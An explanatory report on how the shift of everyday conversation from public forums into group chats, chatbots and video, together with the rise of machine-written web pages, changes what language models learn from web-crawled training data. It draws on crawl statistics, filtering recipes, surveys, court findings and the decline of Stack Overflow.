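# How the move of human conversation into closed channels changes what language models learn from

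## How public conversation becomes training data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on what people have written. Its developers take most of that writing from the public web. Much everyday conversation seems to have moved to group chats, members-only forums and chatbots, and many websites now block the programs that collect text for AI companies. Models may therefore be learning about people from a changing sample of what people say. Researchers have studied several steps in this process, but no experiment has traced all of it, from a person who stops posting to a model that behaves differently.

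A patient whose doctor brushed off her back pain might write four angry sentences about it on a public health forum, under a pseudonym, and paste the same sentences into her family's group chat. On the forum, one stranger tells her to get a second opinion, another defends the doctor, and a third describes the same thing happening at another clinic. In the group chat, her brother replies with a thumbs-down, and her mother phones her. The forum thread has a web address that any visitor can open, while the chat messages stay on the family's phones. Only the thread can go on to become training data, though most threads do not.

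### From a page to a corpus

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and stores their text. Before reading a forum, it should fetch a file named robots.txt, in which the site's owner states which crawlers may read which pages. Nothing forces the crawler to obey it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes the system as relying on good faith, but cites tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed the file.

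Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes a free archive of web pages, and most openly documented training corpora start from it. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, site owners can keep its crawler, CCBot, off their pages with two lines in robots.txt. The same document explains that CCBot generally stores a random subset of a site's pages, so the patient's thread may be missing by chance alone. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts for two weeks of crawling. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive.

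Developers then discard most of this text. The filters for C4, an early corpus built from a single crawl in 2019, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and removed any page containing a word from a "bad words" list, so one crude reply could have deleted the patient's whole thread. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger corpus, FineWeb, built from 96 crawls. The first filters left 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing near-duplicates within each crawl left 20 trillion, and further rules left 15 trillion.

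Two of those further rules affect conversation. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A thread of one-line replies typed on a phone could fail both tests. Penedo's team chose the thresholds because models trained on the remaining text scored better on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, but those scores don't show whose opinions the rules removed. FineWeb is also an English corpus, and about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass its language test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

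*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the later steps. The team released the data for every stage of a model's training. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filtering for language, length, spam and repetition left 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents, contributed to the final mix. This ratio exaggerates the loss because different crawls often collect the same page, and exact copies alone made up 67% of the 38.8 billion. The last cut, however, removed distinct pages based on their subject and a classifier's score for quality. The final mix favoured science and software. Web pages supplied 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens, and academic papers and code supplied most of the rest.

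How much conversation ends up in the training data depends heavily on the quality filter. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by type of page and examines which pages two widely used filters would keep. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them for similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

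| Type of page | Share of cleaned corpus | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Forum talk's share of the corpus is nearly three times as large under one filter as under the other. A developer's choice of filter can therefore shrink or enlarge the share of ordinary conversation even if people post as much as before, and could offset part of a decline in public posting. FineWeb-Edu roughly doubles the share of pages about health and roughly halves the share of comment threads, so it has opposing effects on the patient's thread, which is both.

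All these figures describe published recipes for training data. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat the curation of pretraining data as a trade secret, and that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Outsiders know only in outline what the strongest commercial models are trained on.

### What a model learns by predicting text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. This minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

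Suppose a corpus holds 100 posts that begin "I told my doctor about the pain and she". Seventy continue with "listened" and thirty with "shrugged". The best possible prediction gives "listened" a 70% probability and "shrugged" 30%. The model learns this proportion from what people wrote, without being told that doctors mostly listen. It learns norms the same way. If strangers usually answer the "shrugged" posts by suggesting a second opinion, the model learns that this is the thing to say to someone whose doctor shrugged.

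Real models condition on far more than one sentence, including the tone of the page, the kind of site and whatever the writer said earlier. They therefore learn different continuations for a patients' forum and a medical association's website. A pretrained model is closer to a repertoire of speakers than a single set of opinions. It also learns quirks of what people put online. Penedo and colleagues found that religious words in FineWeb tend to be associated with romance, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles", which probably reflects the business of dating sites more than the habits of believers.

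Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It commonly has three parts: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often ones that a program can check. The parts and their order vary. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, includes Apertus 1.5, a model family whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference training, and a version of Olmo 3 that skips supervised fine-tuning.

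Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning, uses 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. About one example in seven comes from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, so some conversation from a closed channel enters training at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues say that training the base model took more than 90% of their computing. That figure measures how much text the model processed, and it doesn't show how much each stage shapes the finished assistant's values.

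Between the two stages, Ettinger's team added a shorter one, called midtraining, that used 100 billion selected tokens. Nearly 6% of these tokens came from Reddit discussions that another model had rewritten as quiz questions. A model can still learn facts from discussions rewritten this way, but little of the argument between people remains.

### Five ways a conversation stays out

The open-web sample, the text that a crawler can fetch without a login, payment or special permission and that survives filtering, can miss the patient's complaint for five reasons that have nothing to do with filters:

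- She never says it.
- She says it only in a private or encrypted group, such as the family chat.
- She posts it behind a login or a paywall, for instance on a members-only forum.
- The forum's owner lets any human visitor read the thread but refuses crawlers.
- The owner sells access, so that only a company with a licence may take the text.

Licensing already shows up in robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but disallow those of its rivals. Their articles are no longer part of the open-web sample, though they remain in some companies' corpora.

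Some paywalls do not stop web crawlers. Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list how the project's crawler, CCBot, treats subscription sites. Greg Lindahl replied for the project that CCBot never tries to log in and sends no cookies, but that some paywalls work only if the visitor's browser runs JavaScript. If the site's owner has not also blocked CCBot in robots.txt, the crawler cannot detect these paywalls. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises Alex Reisner's November 2025 investigation in *The Atlantic*, which found millions of articles from subscription news sites in Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl replied that the *Atlantic* article made "false and misleading claims", including the charge that it had lied to publishers.

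Speakers decide whether to keep quiet and whether to use a group chat, while site owners decide whether to refuse crawlers and whether to sell the site's data. A login wall involves both, since the owner builds it and the speaker chooses to talk behind it. Researchers can count the sites that refuse crawlers because robots.txt files are public and Common Crawl archives old copies. Roughly a tenth of the million most-visited websites now block OpenAI's training crawler. Silence leaves no comparable record, so researchers have to ask people what they have stopped saying or infer it from falling numbers of posts.

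The two kinds of decision also damage a sample differently. When a forum's owner blocks crawlers, the sample loses everyone on that forum, whatever they think of their doctors, but the text still exists and could be collected later if the owner sells it or changes the policy. If the patient never writes her complaint, there is no text to collect. She may also have decided not to write it because of what it would have said, perhaps fearing that the clinic would recognise her. When the chance of being in a sample depends on the thing being measured, statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

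### The dark forest

The popular account of why people withdraw from public conversation online comes from Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, Strickler (2019) borrowed an image from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, whose science fiction depicts a universe that seems empty because any civilisation that reveals itself risks destruction. Strickler argues that people online go quiet for a similar reason and regroup in places such as Slack channels, private Instagram accounts, invitation-only message boards and text groups. According to Metalabel's *What is it*, the writer Venkatesh Rao replied within a week with a wider map of the internet that included what he called the "cozyweb".

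Strickler's list also includes newsletters and podcasts. His category is based on relief from social pressure, which a space can offer while remaining open to crawlers. A free newsletter with a public archive, for example, may feel sheltered to its readers, but CCBot can fetch it like any other page.

In a later essay, Strickler argues that his original worry has come true and extreme voices have filled the public spaces other people left. He adds the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of "hidden transcripts", the things subordinate people say when their rulers can't hear them. Strickler concludes that "everything private feels real", but Scott is more careful in the passage Strickler quotes, and declines to treat public speech under power as false and private speech as true. The same caution applies to training data, because people in a family chat also have an audience and reasons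 to be tactful.

Erin Kissane criticized the dark forest metaphor in a December 2024 essay that also circulated as Conffab's *against the dark forest* (2024). She grants that it captures a common anxiety, but objects that it turns the companies that built the platforms into faceless monsters, ignores the people those platforms hurt most, many of them outside the United States, and makes retreat look like the only choice. Retreat also suits people who already have contacts and money, while newcomers still need strangers to find them. If she is right, the people who remain in public differ in predictable ways from those who leave, and text crawled from the public web reflects that difference.

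Rao has since revised the theory in the opposite direction. His "Dead Forest" essay appeared in a section of his newsletter that he labels as AI-assisted. It compares private communities to black holes, because outsiders cannot reconstruct what happens inside them, and says that AI has learned from a "fossil public". Rao argues by analogy and offers no measurements. The "fossil public" claim is too strong, because a single recent crawl contained hundreds of millions of new addresses and post-training data includes chatbot conversations. However, new pages do not necessarily contain new conversation, and Rao's narrower point that models are seldom trained on the current talk of closed groups fits the way crawlers work.

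None of these writers distinguishes conversation that has left the public web from conversation that was never on it. Telephone calls, letters and arguments over dinner never entered a training corpus, and a family group chat mostly replaces conversations like these. If the patient would never have posted on the forum, a future model loses no training data when she messages her family. The loss comes from people who would once have posted publicly but no longer do.

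The invented posts about doctors show that the effect depends on who leaves. If twenty of the thirty writers whose doctors shrugged move to group chats and everyone else stays, the corpus holds ten posts about doctors who shrugged and seventy others. The best prediction for "shrugged" falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though the doctors' behavior hasn't changed. If half of each group leaves instead, the corpus shrinks by half and the prediction stays at 30%. We can therefore learn little from counting the people who have gone quiet without some idea of what they would have posted.

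## Evidence that people are saying less in public

Surveys in Britain and the United States give some idea of how many people now post less in public, and company records from a US antitrust trial add detail about Facebook and Instagram. These sources show the drop in posting more clearly than they show where the conversation went.

### Fewer British users say they post

The largest recent drop appears in Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of the UK communications regulator's annual survey. The share of adult social media users who said they actively post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49% in late 2025. About nine in ten online adults used social media in both years, so the change is in what users do rather than how many there are.

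Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over, a sample large enough that chance alone would move the figure by only a point or two. Ofcom's change of method between the two years is a bigger problem, and Ofcom calls the trends "indicative" because of it. Its *Adults Media Literacy Tracker 2022 Technical Report* used the same word for an earlier break in the series and advised readers to treat comparisons across that break with caution.

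The 2024 figures come from Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), which drew on three surveys. Two recruited people only through online panels, and the third also used face-to-face interviews. For its 2026 report, Ofcom returned to a single survey that mixes the two methods. If the 2024 question about posting was in one of the online-only surveys, the earlier sample probably contained more keen internet users, who also post more. In 2024, 37% of the people with the widest range of online activities said they often post, share or comment, compared with 29% of all social media users. Switching to a less keen sample would therefore lower the reported rate of posting even if nobody had changed their habits.

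Other answers in the survey give mixed evidence on whether a different sample explains the fall in posting. In a single year, the share of people who try new websites fell from 70% to 56%, and the share who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks fell from 72% to 59%. Such large drops on several questions at once look like the result of a different sample. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of people who debate on social media had also risen from 26% to 30%, and the share who upload their own videos had risen from 31% to 35%. However, a sample of people much less keen on being online should contain fewer social media users and fewer people who feel confident online, and the new one doesn't. The share who feel confident online was 87% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. Posting probably did fall, but the 12-point drop may exaggerate the change.

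Ofcom found that the share of adults concerned that their online posts might cause them problems in future rose from 43% to 49% over the same period. Ofcom did not show that the worried adults are the ones who post less. Some people may keep quiet for another reason, such as believing that they hold a minority view, as the "spiral of silence" theory proposes.

Ofcom also interviews about 20 people in their homes each year. Some have stopped posting, and others now prefer temporary posts, such as Instagram Stories, to permanent ones. A Story normally disappears after 24 hours, so someone who posts only Stories can count as active in the survey but leave nothing for a crawler to collect.

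Other people keep posting but choose a smaller audience. Ofcom found that 21% of UK internet users had more than one profile on the same platform in 2024, and that 31% of those people kept one profile for their closest friends and another for a wider circle. That is about one in fifteen UK internet users.

### Who still posts in the United States

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses more comparable data from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that draws its sample from home addresses and asked similar questions about social media in 2020 and 2024. The survey interviewed 7,449 US citizens after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election.

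The average number of platforms that people used fell from 2.69 to 2.61. A rough calculation from the margins of error puts the change between a fall of 0.17 and a rise of 0.01, so the average alone is weak evidence of withdrawal. The rise in people who use no social media is clearer. Their share grew by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30, with little change among the ages in between. Heavy users of many platforms also became slightly more common, which helps explain why the average barely moved. The 2020 survey took place during the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to be online, so part of the later decline may be a return to normal.

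A person can use a platform every day and never write on it. The survey asked how often people post about politics, but only for Facebook and Twitter/X. Törnberg turned the answers into an estimate of whose posts a reader would see. He gave each person a score for posting frequency, from 20 for several times a day, through 10, 5 and 2, to 0 for never. He then multiplied the score by the person's survey weight, which corrects for groups that are too large or too small in the sample:

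partisan lean of posts = Σ *w*·*f*·(*D* − *R*) / Σ *w*·*f*

Here *w* is the survey weight and *f* is the posting score. *D* is 1 for someone who voted Democratic and 0 for everyone else, and *R* is defined the same way for Republican voters.

Suppose a platform has ten equally weighted users, six Democrats and four Republicans. The users lean Democratic by 20 points. If one Democrat has a posting score of 5, one Republican has a score of 20, and the other eight users never post, the posts lean Republican by 60 points.

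Posting on Twitter/X also shifted. When Törnberg weighted users by how much they posted, Democrats led by about 45 points in 2020 and Republicans led slightly in 2024, a swing of about 50 points. Without the weighting, users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. The scores used as weights only approximate how much people post, and a few frequent posters can dominate the result, as in the invented example. But Törnberg used the same scores in both years, so the weighting could not have produced the shift by itself, though it may have exaggerated it. The mix of people posting changed far more than the mix of people reading, and this kind of selective loss can distort training data.

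Törnberg also measured partisan hostility as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. On both platforms, people with wider gaps posted more about politics. Average posting fell at every level of hostility between 2020 and 2024, but the most hostile people still posted the most, and the link between hostility and posting grew stronger on Twitter/X. Moderates already posted little, so they now contribute an even smaller share of the political talk that readers see. The question covered only political posts, so the results don't show who still writes about other subjects, such as back pain.

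### What the Meta trial revealed

Some of the most specific evidence about posting comes from the US government's attempt to break up Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia cited internal Meta data showing that in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Over the previous two years, the share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

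These figures measure what people view, so they could fall even if everyone's friends posted as much as before. Meta withheld Reels, the short videos its algorithm recommends, from a control group of Instagram users and found that people who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app. If someone who spent 10 of every 100 minutes on friends' posts added 48 minutes of Reels, the share of their time spent on friends' posts would drop from 10% to less than 7%.

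The court also found that users "have become far less likely to post publicly" and now share mainly through private messages. It attributed this partly to the spread of smartphones, from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, which made group chats convenient. Social norms also turned against broadcasting updates to hundreds of acquaintances.

This finding rests on executives' testimony and internal presentations, and the opinion gives no count of posts. Meta also had a reason to stress the change, because the government accused it of neglecting friends' content and Meta answered that friends had stopped supplying it. But the government's own exhibits support Meta on this point. In one, an internal Instagram presentation, staff wrote that they were "running out" of posts from friends and family to show. The supply had not run out entirely, since Facebook raised the amount of friends' content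 in some users' feeds by 20% in a test.

The government has appealed. According to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026), Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling. The dispute is mainly about whether Meta holds a monopoly, a question that matters little here.

The court also describes users as tending to scroll through recommended videos and send the ones they like to a friend or a group. This suggests that people have not simply moved their old posts into messages, since a forwarded video with a laughing emoji contains much less of the sender's own writing than a status update did.

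### Withdrawal and migration

If the patient from the earlier example stops posting on the health forum, she has withdrawn from public conversation. If she tells her family's group chat what she would have told the forum, her conversation has migrated. She might instead make a video, join another public site or drop the subject. A survey that records only whether she posts cannot show whether she now complains in private or has stopped complaining.

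Messaging apps are very widely used. WhatsApp has more than 3 billion users, according to Aaj English TV's *WhatsApp surpasses 3b users, says Meta CEO*. Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that WhatsApp traffic had peaked at a record 30 million messages per second during the football World Cup final. Ofcom found that 82% of UK internet users were on WhatsApp in 2024. Discord, where people talk in chat communities that require an account, had more than 200 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Chat Platform Discord Is Said to File Confidentially for IPO* (2026).

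None of these figures shows that people moved from public sites. WhatsApp reached 100 million monthly users in the United States in July 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that Meta was promoting it there as a way for iPhone and Android owners to chat with each other. A family that switches from text messages to WhatsApp has moved from one closed channel to another. User counts would be even less informative for Telegram, which combines private chats with public channels, or for paid newsletters, which most subscribers only read.

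Public posting can also decline without anyone changing their habits, as older posters are replaced by young people who never started. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* found that 63% of British children aged 8 to 14 use WhatsApp. In the United States, more than half of adults aged 18 to 24 visit Discord each month, according to figures in EMARKETER's *Discord's IPO bid spotlights community spaces as ad opportunities*. Many young people may learn to talk online in closed groups, and if they never post in public, their absence from the open web would affect future training data.

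Some people who left one public platform kept talking on another. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links people shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. On Twitter/X, the share of links to left or centre-left outlets fell from 64% to 44%. Bluesky, a newer rival, had a strongly left-leaning user base in 2024. The political mix of the two platforms' combined users resembled that of Twitter in 2020.

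The team calls this comparison qualitative, but the election survey gives it some support. Törnberg found that users of smaller platforms, a group that includes Bluesky, had shifted about 20 points towards the Democrats. The group did not grow significantly, which suggests that platforms like Bluesky took in only some of the people who left, although departures from right-wing platforms could also have hidden new arrivals on the left.

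Public speech can also go missing from text corpora when people switch from writing to video. Short videos now take up most of the time that Americans spend on Instagram, and the number of British people who upload their own videos was rising until at least 2024. Someone who talks to a camera about her doctor is still speaking in public, but her words won't appear in a text corpus unless someone transcribes the video.

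Some large public sites for written conversation have grown. Threads, Meta's public text app, had passed 500 million monthly users by July 2026. Reddit (2025) reported 116 million daily users for the third quarter of 2025, 19% more than a year earlier. But Reddit's figure counts visitors, whether or not they write anything. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management described machine translation as a major driver of growth outside the United States, and translation can bring new readers to old threads. PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with $585M revenue in Q3* mentions more than 23 billion posts and comments. This running total can rise even if people write less each year, as long as they add posts faster than they delete them.

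Reddit's growth suggests that people are still interested in public forums, but it doesn't show whether they contribute as much as before. The number of new posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has fallen by more than half, and chatbots are a more likely cause than group chats.

To show that people moved from public posting to private messaging, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record both. No published study appears to have done this. Törnberg mentions a move to group chats in his introduction, but the survey he used covered seven social media platforms and did not ask about WhatsApp or Discord, so someone who left Facebook for a WhatsApp group could give the same answers as someone who just left Facebook. Di Martino and colleagues followed individual accounts from 2020 to 2024, but only those that remained on Twitter/X.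 The court's finding about Meta's apps, which includes no figures, is therefore the best direct evidence that private sharing replaced public posting.

### How much of this talk was ever on the open web

Even if a move from Facebook to WhatsApp were proven, the open-web sample might lose very little. The court calls the old Facebook feed "semi-public" because people typically posted there for their friends. Common Crawl's crawler never logs in, so it could not have read a status update visible only to friends, and the sample loses nothing when the person who wrote that update switches to a group chat.

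The loss to training data depends instead on how much people write where any visitor can read it, such as in forum threads, blog comments and posts from public accounts. Neither Ofcom nor the court counted these separately, and Törnberg's figures on posting cover only political posts on two platforms. People who grow wary of posting to their friends may well become warier of posting to strangers too, but nobody has measured how closely the two are correlated.

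In Britain and the United States, a smaller share of social media users probably post now than a few years ago. The people who post about politics on Twitter/X are also a very different group from those who did so in 2020. It is unknown how much of the missing talk continues in private in either country.

Even the decline in posting is uncertain outside the UK and the US, because these surveys cover only UK adults and US citizens, and the court considered only American users. The pattern could be quite different in Brazil and India, where WhatsApp was a staple while it was still catching on in the United States, according to Fortune. If people there moved their everyday conversations straight from phone calls and text messages to WhatsApp, they may have had less public conversation to give up.

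## Conversation with chatbots and machine-written text on the web

Some people who would once have asked strangers for help now ask a chatbot. If the patient with back pain types her complaint into ChatGPT, she may get the same advice the forum gave her, to seek a second opinion. But nobody defends the doctor or describes the same thing happening at another clinic. The exchange stays in the company's logs, where crawlers cannot reach it, so only the company could train a model on it, if its terms allow.

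Chatbots also add text to the public web, because people use them to write articles, product pages and posts. They can therefore reduce the amount of human writing in the open-web sample while adding machine-written text, and later models train on the result. Researchers have measured the loss of human writing on one large forum and estimated how much machine-written text the web now holds. Nobody has shown that this text replaces what people would otherwise have written.

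About half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center. Many of their chats don't reduce what gets posted on the public web, because without a chatbot these people would have run a search, checked a manual or asked a colleague. To detect a drop in public posts, researchers need a site where people used to post the kinds of questions they now ask a chatbot.

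### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The number of questions and answers programmers posted on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within six months the weekly figure was about 40,000.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) estimates how much of this sudden drop was due to ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with four forums whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming forums, one in Russian and one in Chinese. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, although some people there reached it through VPNs. The other two forums covered university-level and research-level mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT at the time did poorly even on advanced high-school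 mathematics.

The team used a method called difference-in-differences, which in simplified form fits this equation to the weekly counts:

log(posts) = platform + week + *β* × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)

The platform term accounts for lasting differences in size between the forums, and the week term accounts for events that affect all of them, such as holidays. *β* is the remaining change on Stack Overflow relative to the other forums. Suppose posts fall by a third on Stack Overflow and by 11% on the other forums. Stack Overflow then has 0.67/0.89, or about 75%, of the posts it would have had if it had followed the others, a relative fall of 25%.

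The 2023 preprint estimated *β* at −0.17, a fall of 1 − *e*^(−0.17), or 15.6%. Later accounts often cite 25% for the same decline. The 15.6% is an average over the whole period after the release, including the first weeks, when few programmers had changed their habits. The weekly estimates grew over time and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), gives an average of 15% and includes the 25% figure in its summary.

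The team regards 25% as a lower bound, because some users of the comparison forums probably turned to ChatGPT too. That holds only if nothing else affected Stack Overflow alone that winter, but the site also banned machine-written answers, as Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024) note in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*. Removing such answers would lower the number of posts, so questions are a cleaner measure. The preprint estimated that questions fell by 12% on average, a smaller drop that was only marginally significant.

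A survey of 89,184 developers in May 2023 supports the team's explanation. Those who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit Stack Overflow often or to post there, even after the team adjusted for experience, country and type of job. The survey questioned each person only once, so some may have avoided Stack Overflow before they tried ChatGPT. Still, activity on Stack Overflow followed the same trend as on the other forums until ChatGPT was released and then diverged, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise.

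### Which questions people stopped asking

The training data would have lost little if ChatGPT had replaced only repetitive questions from beginners. To check whether it had, the team counted the upvotes and downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks. The average numbers of both barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Posting also fell by similar amounts among newcomers and people who had already written more than 100 posts. The votes are weaker evidence than the posters' experience, because they depend on which readers are still there to vote.

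The decline varied by subject. Among 69 programming languages and tools, the most widely used tended to lose the most posts, with Python and JavaScript among the hardest hit. Questions about CUDA, which programmers use to run AI software on graphics cards, may even have increased slightly. One would expect this pattern if chatbots are best at the subjects people have already written about most in public.

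The type of question changed as well. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, which found that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Sharma concludes that the space left for people is "where problems haven't been solved before".

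Counts by Da Silva and colleagues for the five months before and after the release also suggest that the mix of questions changed. Questions fell by 14% and answers by 22%. The number of unanswered questions hardly changed, from 249,617 to 248,703, so their share of all questions rose from 37% to 43%. This could be because the questions were harder or because fewer people were willing to answer. The counts are not compared with other forums, so they can't separate the effect of the release from any decline that would have happened anyway.

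Together, these results show that as Stack Overflow shrank, routine questions became scarcer and unusual ones made up a larger share. If patients behaved the same way, questions about ordinary back pain would disappear from health forums before questions about rare diseases, and a model trained on those forums would overestimate how common the rare diseases are. No study has yet tested whether health forums have changed in this way.

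### Posting in 2026

The decline continued long after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

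In July 2026, programmers posted 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month in the site's history. The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

The comparison with other forums ends in May 2023, so it cannot show how much chatbots contributed to the later collapse. Users had complained for years about hostile moderation on Stack Overflow but still asked more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, so moderation alone is a poor explanation for such a fast decline. The decline may also have reinforced itself, as fewer answers gave people less reason to ask. Researchers could not easily repeat the comparison today, because chatbots have become good at mathematics too.

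About 24 million old questions and 36 million answers are still online, and developers can keep training on them. But new public discussion has nearly stopped, including discussion of tools that appeared after most of the archive was written.

Chatbots can take over programming questions especially easily because a programmer can run the suggested code and see whether it works. Someone who wants sympathy, or to know how other patients coped, may still prefer people. Stack Overflow's 99% decline is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can displace a public forum, but a poor guide to what will happen to other kinds of conversation.

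### How much of the web is machine-written

The most thorough estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

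A crawl mixes old pages with new ones, and the share of machine-written text is higher among the new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the date the archive first saved them. By mid-2025, about 35% of the new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated that 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026 were primarily AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. Graphite counted only articles, so its figure does not apply to new pages in general.

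| Estimate | Pages covered | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, crawled in August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, crawled in August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, crawled in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, crawled in July 2026 and dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |

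The 35% figure from Bestvater and colleagues is based on pages that carry a publication date. According to Pew Research Center's account of the methods, these make up only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl and are not a random subset.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is puzzling because both figures describe English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart, and both teams used the same detector. That detector, Open Pangram, is a language model that Pangram Labs trained to tell human writing from machine writing. The teams handled its mistakes differently, which explains part of the gap.

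A detector misses some machine-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, then:

share flagged = *p* × (share of machine pages caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of human pages wrongly flagged)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 English pages are machine-written. A detector that catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest will flag 216 machine-written pages and about 32 human ones. It will therefore flag about 25% of all the pages, although 30% are machine-written.

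These error rates come from Visokay and colleagues. To measure false alarms, they ran the detector on crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little machine-written text, and counted every flag as a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they used collections of text of known origin. The detector caught 72% of the machine-written text in one large English collection, but only 36% in a collection in other languages. The non-English collection contained output from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages in the crawls were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The 17.0% figure is therefore much less certain than the English one.

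Visokay's team also ran a second detector on pages with English text, but they estimated that it did little better than chance on real web pages, so the English figure depends mostly on Open Pangram.

Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share of flagged pages, using a cut-off that wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. If their detector also caught 72% of machine-written pages, correcting for both errors would raise their 10% only to about 13%. The corrected share would reach 32.8% only if the detector missed more than 70% of machine-written pages. The two studies used different cut-offs, and a stricter cut-off misses more of these pages. Visokay's team also removed menus and similar clutter before running the detector, and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These choices may account for the rest of the gap, but neither study tested whether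 they do.

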